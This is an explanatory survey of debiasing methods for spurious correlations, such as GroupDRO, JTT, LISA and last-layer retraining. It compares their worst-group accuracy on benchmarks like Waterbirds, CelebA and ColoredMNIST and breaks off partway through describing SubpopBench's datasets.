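# Does any debiasing method win across spurious-correlation benchmarks, and how does the choice of benchmark change the ranking?

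## Spurious correlations, groups and the standard benchmarks

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct label that holds in the training data but may not hold when the model is used. Models often learn to rely on such links. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, cite two practical cases: chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at new hospitals, and hate speech detectors that relied on dialect and raised too many false alarms. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this, often called debiasing or group robustness methods. They compare these methods on a handful of public datasets, but the best method differs from one comparison to another.

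### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

The usual teaching example is Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). It combines two existing image collections by pasting birds cut from their original photographs onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to distinguish waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds. There are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land.

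Labelling every bird on a water background a waterbird, and every other bird a landbird, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. A large neural network can memorize the other 240, and then almost nothing in the training loss pushes it to learn the shape of the bird. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%.

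*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem without images to show how a model comes to rely on a spurious feature. Each example has a core feature that reliably indicates the class, a spurious feature that has a correlation of 0.8 with the class, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature has four times the scale of the core feature, so a linear model learns it sooner. The trained model used the spurious feature for most examples and memorized the exceptions, where that feature pointed to the wrong class, from the noise. It therefore did badly on new exceptions, even though the core feature alone would have given an error probability of about 10⁻¹¹. When Idrissi and colleagues discarded majority examples until the spurious feature no longer predicted the class, the model used the core feature instead.

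### Groups, ERM and worst-group accuracy

The attribute is the feature that is spuriously correlated with the label, here the background. A group consists of all examples with the same label and attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. If 𝒴 is the set of labels and 𝒜 is the set of attribute values, the set of groups is 𝒢 = 𝒴 × 𝒜.

A minority group is a group with few training examples, usually one in which the spurious link is broken, though usage varies a little. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines minority groups within each class, so the 66,874 non-blond men in the face dataset CelebA count as a minority group even though they are 41% of its training images. The paper uses "worst group" only for the group with the lowest test accuracy, which is often, but not necessarily, the smallest training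 group.

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It picks the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Groups do not appear in this formula, so 56 images out of 4,795 count for about 1.2% of the objective. ERM is the baseline that every debiasing method tries to beat, and the usual score is worst-group accuracy (WGA). If Acc_g(θ) is the share of test examples in group g that the model classifies correctly, then

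$$\text{WGA}(\theta) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \text{Acc}_g(\theta)$$

An invented test set of 1,000 bird photographs shows how far WGA and average accuracy can part.

| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

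Average accuracy is 95%, but WGA is 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The model misclassifies 18 of the 30 waterbirds on land. If it got all 30 right, average accuracy would rise by only 1.8 points, to 96.8%, while WGA would double to 80%, and landbirds on water would become the worst group. Real results are similar. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% WGA for ERM.

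Average accuracy also depends on the mix of groups in the test set. With equal numbers in each group, the same invented classifier would average 79%. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by each group's share of the training data before reporting an average. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, instead reports plain accuracy over all test images. Its average for ERM on Waterbirds is 84.1%, against 97.3% in the earlier work, although its WGA is higher (69.1% against 60.0%). The difference in weighting probably explains much of the gap in the averages.

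Computing WGA requires group labels, which annotate the attribute value for each test example. Debiasing methods differ in whether they also need these labels for training, for validation (the held-out data researchers use to choose settings), or for neither.

### The datasets that recur

Eight datasets appear repeatedly. The example counts below come from Yang and colleagues, except for ColoredMNIST, which is not among their 12 datasets. The number of groups is the number of labels times the number of attribute values.

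| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Groups | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | Blond or not, from a celebrity's photograph | Gender, as annotated | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comment or not | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | 16 | 148,304 | 1,003 |
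| MultiNLI | Second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or neither | Negation word in the second sentence | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 (follows, with negation) |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 4 | 2,276 | 196 |
| NICO++ | 60 image classes | Six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light | 360 | 62,657 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray with or without signs of illness | Race and gender combined, six values | 12 | 167,093 | 506 |
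| ColoredMNIST | Handwritten digit 0–4 or 5–9 | Red or green ink | 4 | 50,000 or 60,000 | About 3,750 or 4,500 (estimate) |

These are training counts; the sizes of the test groups, which limit how precisely anyone can measure WGA, belong with the discussion of noise.

Some of the names cover more than one dataset. CivilComments exists in a second, coarser version, which merges the eight identities into a single yes-or-no attribute. Idrissi and colleagues count 269,038 training comments in it, four groups, and 12,731 comments in the smallest. That group is more than twelve times the size of its counterpart in the table, so a WGA from one version says little about a WGA from the other. Hill and colleagues, who use the coarse version, list several earlier papers on each side. (Anyone who looks up Waterbirds in the table of group counts by Idrissi and colleagues should know that it has land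 and water interchanged.)

ColoredMNIST is the most artificial of the eight. Arjovsky and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) by coloring the grayscale handwritten digits of MNIST. Each image is first labeled by whether its digit is below five. That label is flipped at random in 25% of cases, and the digit is then given a color that mostly agrees with the resulting label. The training data are divided into two sets, called environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), each environment holds 30,000 images, and color disagrees with the label in 20% of one and 10% of the other. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) gives 25,000 images per environment. The estimates in the table follow from these rates. Across the two environments, color disagrees with the label in 15% of images, which are split about evenly between two groups. In the test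 environment, color disagrees with the label 90% of the time.

ColoredMNIST is also unusual in its label noise, because of which a classifier using only the digit can expect to score at most 75%. Color predicts the label with 80% to 90% accuracy during training, so it is the better predictor until the test reverses the correlation. On Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, apart from some known labeling errors, so the bird's shape would be a better predictor than the background even in training.

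### Four kinds of shift

Researchers file all these datasets under "spurious correlations", but the datasets differ in what makes their worst groups hard. Yang and colleagues sort the causes by splitting each input x into core features x_core, which determine the label, and an attribute a, which does not. Bayes' rule then divides a model's prediction into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

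They assume that the first factor stays the same between training and test. Problems come from the middle factor (attribute) or the last factor (class) and take four basic forms.

- **Spurious correlation.** An attribute value is much more common with one label than it is overall, which inflates the middle factor for that label. In Waterbirds, 85.2% of training images with a water background show a waterbird, against 1.6% of those with a land background.
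- **Attribute imbalance.** Some attribute values are rare, whatever the label. Only about 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs contain one of the listed negation words.
- **Class imbalance.** Some labels are rare. Blond people make up 14.9% of CelebA's training images.
- **Attribute generalization.** Some attribute values turn up at test time without any training examples. For NICO++, Yang and colleagues took every pairing of class and context with fewer than 75 images out of the training set and kept it for validation and testing, which is why its smallest training group is empty.

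Most of the recurring datasets combine several of these types. Yang and colleagues classify seven of these datasets. They assign spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance to Waterbirds; spurious correlation and class imbalance to CelebA; attribute and class imbalance to CivilComments and CheXpert; and every type except spurious correlation to NICO++. The other two have a single type, spurious correlation for MetaShift and attribute imbalance for MultiNLI. Of all 12 datasets they classify, six combine types.

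Only three of the seven datasets are classified as "spurious correlation", and even among those the strength of the link between attribute and label varies widely. Yang and colleagues measure it by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 when each determines the other. Waterbirds scores 0.67, MetaShift 0.13 and CelebA 0.11. MultiNLI and NICO++ score 0.04, CivilComments 0.02, and CheXpert less than 0.001.

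MultiNLI's mutual information is low even though a negation word raises the share of contradictions from 30.0% to 76.1%. This is because mutual information measures the link across the whole dataset, and few sentences contain a negation word. A method that copes well with the background in Waterbirds, which helps classify nearly every image, won't necessarily cope as well with a rare word.

### What it would mean for one method to dominate

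Write w(m, d) for the WGA of method m on dataset d. The claim that m dominates can then mean any of the following:

- **Best everywhere:** w(m, d) is at least as high as any rival's on every dataset d.
- **Best on average:** the mean of w(m, d) over the datasets is higher than any rival's.
- **Never significantly worse:** there is no dataset on which a statistical test puts a rival ahead of m.

Later sections use all three senses because the evidence for each is different. Results from Idrissi and colleagues show how the three can lead to different conclusions. They compared several methods, including GroupDRO, which keeps shifting weight to the group with the highest current loss, and two simpler ways of using group labels in training. SUBG discards examples until all groups are the size of the smallest, and RWG draws examples from small groups more often. Each figure is a WGA averaged over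 five runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments (coarse) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |
| SUBG | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| RWG | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |

GroupDRO has the best average of the three methods, though it trails SUBG and RWG on Waterbirds and CivilComments. The only difference among the three that is significant at the 5% level is GroupDRO's lead on MultiNLI. Its lead on average also depends on that dataset, since without it SUBG averages 82.2 and GroupDRO and RWG tie at 81.3.

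Adding a dataset to the suite can disprove a claim that a method is best everywhere or never significantly worse, but it can't make a false claim true. A method's average can rise or fall with the added dataset, so whoever picks the datasets can influence which method wins. Noisy results make the "never significantly worse" standard easier to meet. On Waterbirds, for example, GroupDRO scores two points below SUBG, but GroupDRO's own runs have a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

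In the strictest sense, a method wins only if it is best on every benchmark, and two datasets are enough to show that none of the compared methods does. Using scores that Yang and colleagues had published, Bell and colleagues found that the top method on Waterbirds, deep feature reweighting (DFR), was the second worst on NICO++. DFR refits only a network's final layer, using data with equal numbers from each group. Bell and colleagues note that the usual response to such a conflict is to average the scores.

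## How the methods work, and where theory says each should succeed or fail

Most debiasing methods change how much each example counts in training, some blend examples together, and last-layer methods refit only the final layer of an already trained network. The table lists the group labels each method needs to fit the model. In the usual comparisons, researchers also use validation data with group labels to choose every method's settings, including those of ERM.

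| Method | What it changes | Group labels needed for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Class reweighting, resampling or subsampling | Balance of the classes | None |
| Group reweighting, resampling or subsampling | Balance of the groups | All training examples |
| GroupDRO | Weights of the groups, during training | All training examples |
| JTT (Just Train Twice) | Number of copies of examples that an early model got wrong | None |
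| Mixup | Replaces examples with blends of random pairs | None |
| LISA | Replaces examples with blends of selected pairs | All training examples |
| Last-layer retraining (LLR) | Final layer, refitted on held-out data | None |
| DFR | Final layer, refitted on group-balanced held-out data | Held-out examples only |

### Balancing by weight or by deletion

Group reweighting divides each example's loss by the share of the training set that its group makes up. If p̂_g is the share of group g, the objective is

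$$L_{\text{RW}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

On Waterbirds, reweighting gives a waterbird on land a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4, so each of the four groups contributes a quarter of the objective. Resampling has the same effect on average because it draws from every group equally often. Subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which leaves only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

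When all four groups count equally, half the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background alone doesn't predict the type of bird. This works only if the group labels record the attribute that the model would otherwise exploit. The smallest group must also have enough examples for the model to learn the core feature. Reweighting can't add a group that has no training examples, as happens in NICO++.

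Balancing the classes is a weaker remedy. In CelebA, it raises blond men's share of the objective from 0.9% to 2.9%, but they are still 5.7% of the blond class. Gender also becomes a more useful clue, because 65% of women and 11% of men in the balanced data are blond, compared with 24% and 2% before. Class balancing should therefore help when the worst group suffers mainly because its class is rare. It changes nothing in MultiNLI, where the three classes are already the same size.

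The toy problem of Idrissi and colleagues, which has core, spurious and noise features, shows the effect of group balance. Labels are +1 or −1. The core attribute always equals the label, while the spurious attribute agrees with it in 90% of examples (a correlation of 0.8). The core feature is the core attribute plus Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.15). The spurious feature is built the same way from the spurious attribute and then multiplied by 4.

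Suppose logistic regression starts with all weights at zero. The first gradient step, of size η, moves each weight by η/2 times the average of label times feature:

$$w_{\text{spu}} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}(4 \times 0.8) = 1.6\eta, \qquad w_{\text{core}} = \tfrac{\eta}{2}(1 \times 1) = 0.5\eta$$

After the first step, ignoring the noise features, a typical majority example scores 4(1.6η) + 0.5η = 6.9η in favor of its correct label. A minority example, in which the spurious feature points the wrong way, scores −6.4η + 0.5η = −5.9η, so the model misclassifies it. If the groups are equal in size, the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label, so its weight stays at zero and both kinds of example score 0.5η.

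Reweighting and subsampling give the same first training step on average, but their effects diverge later. Idrissi and colleagues found that the reweighted model's worst-group accuracy fell as training continued, so it needed careful early stopping. This can happen because the model can use the noise features to memorize the minority examples.

### Why weights fade and deletions do not

A network is overparameterized if it has more than enough capacity to fit every training example. In a linear classifier of this kind, the fading of weights follows from the shape of the logistic loss. Write the classifier's weights as a length t times a direction u, and let mᵢ be the margin by which direction u classifies example i correctly. Once all margins are positive, training can always reduce the loss by increasing t. For large t the loss of example i is close to exp(−t mᵢ), and a weight cᵢ on that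 example gives

$$c_i\, e^{-t m_i} = e^{-t\left(m_i - \frac{\ln c_i}{t}\right)}$$

The weight therefore acts like a reduction of (ln cᵢ)/t in the margin. On Waterbirds, the largest group weight is 62 times the smallest, and ln 62 is about 4.1. That difference in weight is equivalent to a margin difference of 0.41 at t = 10 but only 0.004 at t = 1,000. Whatever the weights, gradient descent reaches the max-margin classifier in the limit, whose direction makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Deleting an example removes its term from the loss, which can change the limit.

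*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyzes which features a max-margin classifier uses. Its linear model has a core feature, a spurious feature and N noise features. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weight vector that classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1, and memorizing an example through its noise features makes that vector larger. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples. If the core feature is noisy, a classifier that uses it has to memorize a fixed fraction of all examples, so it needs a larger weight vector than the spurious classifier when the minority is small. Deleting majority examples removes most of that difference.

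"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that, with enough noise features, the worst-group error is at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. A reweighted model without noise features can stay below 1/4. The proof covers only training sets in which majority groups make up at least 99.95% of the examples, far more than the 95% in Waterbirds, but simulations with a 90% majority showed the same pattern. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while large models leveled off at about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better.

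In a much-cited CelebA result from the same work, an overparameterized network trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, against 25.6% for an underparameterized network trained with reweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. The networks differ in both size and method, so the ten-point gap cannot be attributed to either alone. Comparing only large networks shows that the method matters a great deal at that size, because reweighted networks that fitted every training image had worst-group errors above 60%. But Sagawa and colleagues also found that stronger regularization reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, so this comparison does not establish that subsampling beats reweighting with a well-regularized large network. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned regularization and stopping time for both methods, subsampling led by only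 1.3 points on CelebA, less than the standard deviation of either method.

Later work has clarified when reweighting groups changes the model. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, solves a linear model in two regimes. If the training data overlap so that no classifier can fit every example, the weight on a spurious feature depends on the odds that the feature agrees with the label, and is zero when those odds are even, so changing the group proportions changes the model. If a classifier can fit every example, the solution depends only on which kinds of example are present, not on how common they are.

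But real training stops well short of the limit. Hill and colleagues found that a retrained last layer approaches the max-margin solution extremely slowly, so weights may keep some influence for as long as anyone trains. Harm can still occur early. In one of Alavi's simulations, with 1,000 training points, a single example had a core feature that contradicted its label. WGA fell to zero after 873 gradient steps, when the model fitted that example.

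### GroupDRO: weights that follow the loss

If L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g, GroupDRO minimizes the largest of these averages:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Switching abruptly from one group to another makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group, with the weights summing to 1. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random and draw an example from it.
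2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Update the model with the example's gradient, multiplied by q_g.

If four groups each start with a weight of 0.25, the step size is 0.1 and the chosen group's loss is 2, that group's weight rises to 0.289 and the others fall to 0.237 each. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight.

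In a convex problem, training with some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as GroupDRO. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and this equivalence can fail without convexity. Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper gives a counterexample with two data points, in which GroupDRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every choice of fixed weights ends at 1.0. GroupDRO should therefore have its clearest advantage where groups differ in difficulty as well as size, because weights based on size alone may then be badly wrong.

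GroupDRO needs training losses that stay above zero. If the network fits every example, the highest group loss is about zero, and the objective no longer distinguishes one solution from another. Under standard settings, GroupDRO and ERM both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised GroupDRO to 86.7% and left ERM at 37.8%. Sagawa and colleagues describe GroupDRO as no better than ERM without such regularization, but they also report a partial benefit on Waterbirds under standard settings, where GroupDRO reached 76.9% and ERM 60.0%.

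Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. In the regularized Waterbirds model, the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. A refinement of GroupDRO adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training examples and C is a tunable constant, so that small groups get extra weight to offset the expected drop. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. GroupDRO's objective also means that if a group's loss stays high because its labels are wrong, the method will keep adding weight to a group it cannot improve.

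### JTT: using an early model's mistakes

JTT tries to find the minority without group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, define it as follows:

1. Train a first model by ERM for T steps.
2. Collect the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Build a new training set with r copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
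4. Train the final model on this set by ERM.

With r = 1, JTT is ordinary ERM. If the first model misclassifies a share e_g of group g, the group's size changes from n_g to n_g[1 + (r − 1)e_g]. In effect, JTT reweights groups, with weights estimated from the first model's errors. The usual requirement is that those errors fall mostly in minority groups.

On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but those birds made up only 19.1% of the set. The estimates below use the rates Liu and colleagues published and r = 100, the value Alavi used for this dataset.

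| Group | Training images | In the error set | After repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |

More than half the mistakes are waterbirds on water, a majority group from the rarer class. Repeating the mistakes still nearly removes the spurious correlation. Waterbirds go from 85% to about 67% of the images with a water background, and from 2% to about 56% of those with a land background. Leaving waterbirds on water out of the error set would cut their share of the water backgrounds to about 13% and reverse the correlation. When Liu and colleagues did this, WGA fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead replaced each mistake with a random example from the same group, WGA fell by only 0.7 points, so the mix of groups seems to matter far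 more than the individual examples.

JTT therefore depends on error rates differing between groups in roughly the right proportions. The model must learn the spurious feature first, and stage one must stop before the model memorizes the exceptions. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes through the data worked, and much shorter or longer first stages did worse. The signal is weaker when the spurious cue is rare. On MultiNLI, for example, the worst group made up 2.2% of the error set, compared with 1.0% of the training data. Mislabeled examples can also hurt JTT, because a good first model will disagree with their incorrect labels, and JTT then treats them as errors and repeats them r times.

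### Mixup and LISA: which pairs to blend

Mixup trains on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels, with a mixing ratio λ drawn from a Beta distribution:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The pairs are random, and this leaves mixup with no direct means of breaking a group imbalance. Code the label and the attribute as 0 or 1, and blend the attribute in the same way as the image. Because the two examples are independent,

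$$\text{Cov}(a_{\text{mix}}, y_{\text{mix}}) = \mathbb{E}[\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2]\;\text{Cov}(a, y)$$

Blending two examples shrinks the variances of the attribute a and the label y by the same factor, so their correlation does not change. For example, a blend of 70% waterbird on water and 30% landbird on land has a background that is 70% water and a label that is 70% waterbird.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, changed the choice of pairs. Their method, LISA, uses two kinds:

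- **Same label, different attribute.** A waterbird on water blends with a waterbird on land. The background varies while the label stays fixed.
- **Same attribute, different label.** A waterbird on land blends with a landbird on land. The label varies while the background stays fixed.

For each batch, LISA chooses at random between the two kinds of pair, with a probability set by the user. If λ averages one half and the attribute has two values, mixing either kind of pair brings the correlation to zero. On Waterbirds, each pair contains exactly one image from a minority group, so 240 images supply half of the training input. LISA therefore resamples groups as well as blending images, and comparing it only with plain mixup cannot separate the two effects.

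Yao and colleagues tested mixup with and without extra weight on small groups. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 63.7% for ERM, 56.2% for mixup, 85.6% for mixup with the extra weight and 89.2% for LISA. Reweighted mixup therefore achieved most of LISA's gain over plain mixup. On CivilComments, however, mixup alone raised WGA from 56.0% to 67.2%. Mixup also reduces overfitting, which may have helped the worst group.

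LISA provably has a lower worst-group error than ERM and mixup when each group follows a Gaussian distribution. The proof assumes that the core difference between the classes is the same for every attribute value and that the spurious correlation is strong. It also needs many more minority examples than input dimensions, and 56 waterbirds on land would be too few for most image models.

### Last-layer retraining: are the core features there?

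LLR divides a network into a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer that turns those numbers into a prediction. ERM trains the whole network. LLR then discards the final layer and fits a new one, w, on held-out examples while φ stays fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced DFR, which fits w on a group-balanced held-out set D̂:

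$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \hat D} \ell\big(w^\top \phi(x),\, y\big) + \mu \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its strength μ is the only setting to tune. To build D̂, DFR keeps every held-out example of the smallest group and the same number from each of the other groups. It repeats this ten times with different random subsets and averages the weights. Some variants that use fewer labels balance only the classes. Others, such as automatic feature reweighting (AFR), give more weight to held-out examples for which the first model assigned the correct class a low probability. Hill and colleagues attribute most of the gain from LLR to better group balance in the held-out data.

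No choice of w can recover information that φ discards, so LLR works only if ERM has already learned the core features in a form that a linear layer can use. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training on Waterbirds variants and replacing the test backgrounds with plain gray. A network trained with a perfect correlation between bird and background, and therefore no minority examples, had a WGA of 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94.0% on gray ones, close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained only on gray images. The first network had therefore learned to recognize the birds, even though it relied mostly on the background in ordinary images.

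These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, which may have supplied the bird features. The researchers therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a simple spurious digit in the top half and a harder core image in the bottom half. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a new linear layer could recover the core class almost as well as a network trained on the core image alone. When the digit always agreed, recovery still worked if the core image was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a car or truck. Networks also sometimes discard key attributes toward the last layer, according to Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They obtained higher WGA on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all layers.

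### Without side information, the stable feature is not identifiable

Every method above gets its idea of what is spurious from somewhere: group labels, the order in which a network learns, or a validation set. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that some such source is necessary. Their example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and a label Y. In the pooled training data, X₁ agrees with Y 75% of the time and X₂ agrees with it 85% of the time. Two different mechanisms produce exactly these data:

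- X₁ determines Y with 25% noise. X₂ is a spurious copy of Y that is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X₂ determines Y with 15% noise. X₁ is a spurious copy of Y that is right 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

The joint probabilities of X₁, X₂ and Y are identical, so no one can tell the mechanisms apart from pooled data, however much they have. Someone who knows which environment each example came from can tell them apart by checking which feature's accuracy stays the same across environments. Lin and colleagues extend the result to general data pooled from several environments, showing that there is always another choice of stable features that would produce the same distribution of inputs and labels.

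ColoredMNIST follows the first mechanism, with digit shape as X₁ and color as X₂. Lin and colleagues built a reversed version, in which color is stable and shape is spurious, and tested four methods on both. Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples on which a deliberately biased model does poorly. EIIL uses an initial ERM model to infer the environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which was given the true environment labels, is designed to learn features whose best prediction rule is the same in every environment.

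| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy on ColoredMNIST | Test accuracy on its mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL assumes, much as JTT does, that whatever ERM learns first is spurious. This assumption holds on ColoredMNIST, where EIIL has the best score by a small margin, but fails on the dataset's mirror image, where EIIL has the worst score.

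Alavi gives a short proof of how severe the problem is. Suppose an input's two features point to opposite labels. The correct label is the one indicated by the core feature, so any prediction is right if one feature is core and wrong if the other is. A classifier's accuracies on such inputs in the two cases therefore sum to 100%, and one that scores 90% in the first case must score 10% in the second. Selecting settings by WGA on group-labeled validation data avoids this limit because the group labels identify the spurious feature.

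### When removal is learnable

Having environments is not enough if they are all alike. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied how much they must differ, in a linear model with Gaussian noise. The input has d dimensions, of which k carry the stable signal. In environment e, the remaining d − k dimensions follow the label with strengths μ⁽ᵉ⁾:

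$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \text{noise}$$

If μ⁽ᵉ⁾ is the same in every environment, the stable dimensions cannot be identified even with unlimited data. They can be identified, apart from exceptional coincidences, if the differences between environments cover all d − k spurious directions, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. Two environments are enough for a single spurious direction, such as color, but 16 directions would need 17. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and most of the paper's synthetic tests have 16 spurious dimensions and only four environments.

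The amount of data required depends on γ, a measure of how far the spurious features shift between environments. If the shifts are large enough in every spurious direction, the critical number of examples per environment is

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where |ℰ| is the number of environments. Well below n*, every estimator has an error that does not shrink; well above it, a good estimator improves steadily. Halving γ quadruples the data needed, so a few very different environments can be worth more than many similar ones.

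Even then, the computation may be out of reach. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which exhaustive search finds the stable direction from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm can. This depends on an unproved assumption about the hardness of a related search problem, and it concerns the worst case. They list four kinds of structure that make recovery tractable:

- only a few input features carry the stable signal;
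- a matrix of differences between environments clearly separates stable from spurious directions;
- spurious features change their simple correlations with the label between environments, while stable ones do not;
- stable and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment.

In their reading, ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds roughly satisfy the third. That would make these benchmarks some of the easier cases.

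### What theory predicts about a universal winner

The mirror-image argument shows that no method without side information can be best on every dataset. For every dataset on which such a method does well, there is another with identical training data and the opposite correct answers. But the argument covers all possible datasets, and researchers do not choose benchmarks to mirror each other. If the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one in every dataset of a suite, a method that relies on this can win on all of them.

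Nothing comparable rules out a single winner among methods that use group labels, but their conditions for success favor different methods on different data. Subsampling should do well when a large network fits all the training data and the smallest group is still a fair size, but it should do worse when that group has only a handful of examples. GroupDRO should gain most where groups of similar size differ in difficulty, provided that regularization keeps the losses above zero. DFR should be strong on Waterbirds, where a pretrained network already recognizes birds, and weaker where the features are poor or the held-out data hold few examples per group. NICO++, with its 360 groups, may be such a case, which would fit DFR's ranking of first on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++.

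In theory, then, the methods should change rank across any suite of benchmarks that mixes these conditions, though one method could still have the best average. The theorems don't predict how large these reversals will be on real images and text, because they apply to linear models or to limits that training never reaches.

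## Large side-by-side comparisons

If methods change rank from one dataset to another, as theory suggests, the changes should appear when one team trains many methods on many datasets under the same rules. Since 2022, several teams have run such comparisons on photographs, text, medical scans and tables of personal data.

### SubpopBench: 20 methods on 12 datasets

Yang and colleagues published the SubpopBench benchmark in 2023 along with their classification of shifts. They trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 methods on 12 datasets. For each method, including ERM, and each dataset, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, picked the setting that did best on validation data and retrained the model with it using three random seeds. Most of the image models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, and the text models started from BERT, a pretrained language model.

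Seven of the 12 datasets are among the recurring ones described earlier. The other five are:

- **ImageNetBG:** nine classes of object, with the backgrounds swapped at random in the test images.
- **Living17:** 17 classes of living things, with test images from subclasses that never appear in training.
- **MIMIC-CXR:** chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, with the same task and attributes as CheXpert.
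- **CXRMultisite:** X-rays with or without pneumonia, where 90% of the pneumonia patients come from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert.
- **MIMICNotes:** predicting a patient's death from the clinical notes of the first 48 hours in hospital, with gender as the attribute.

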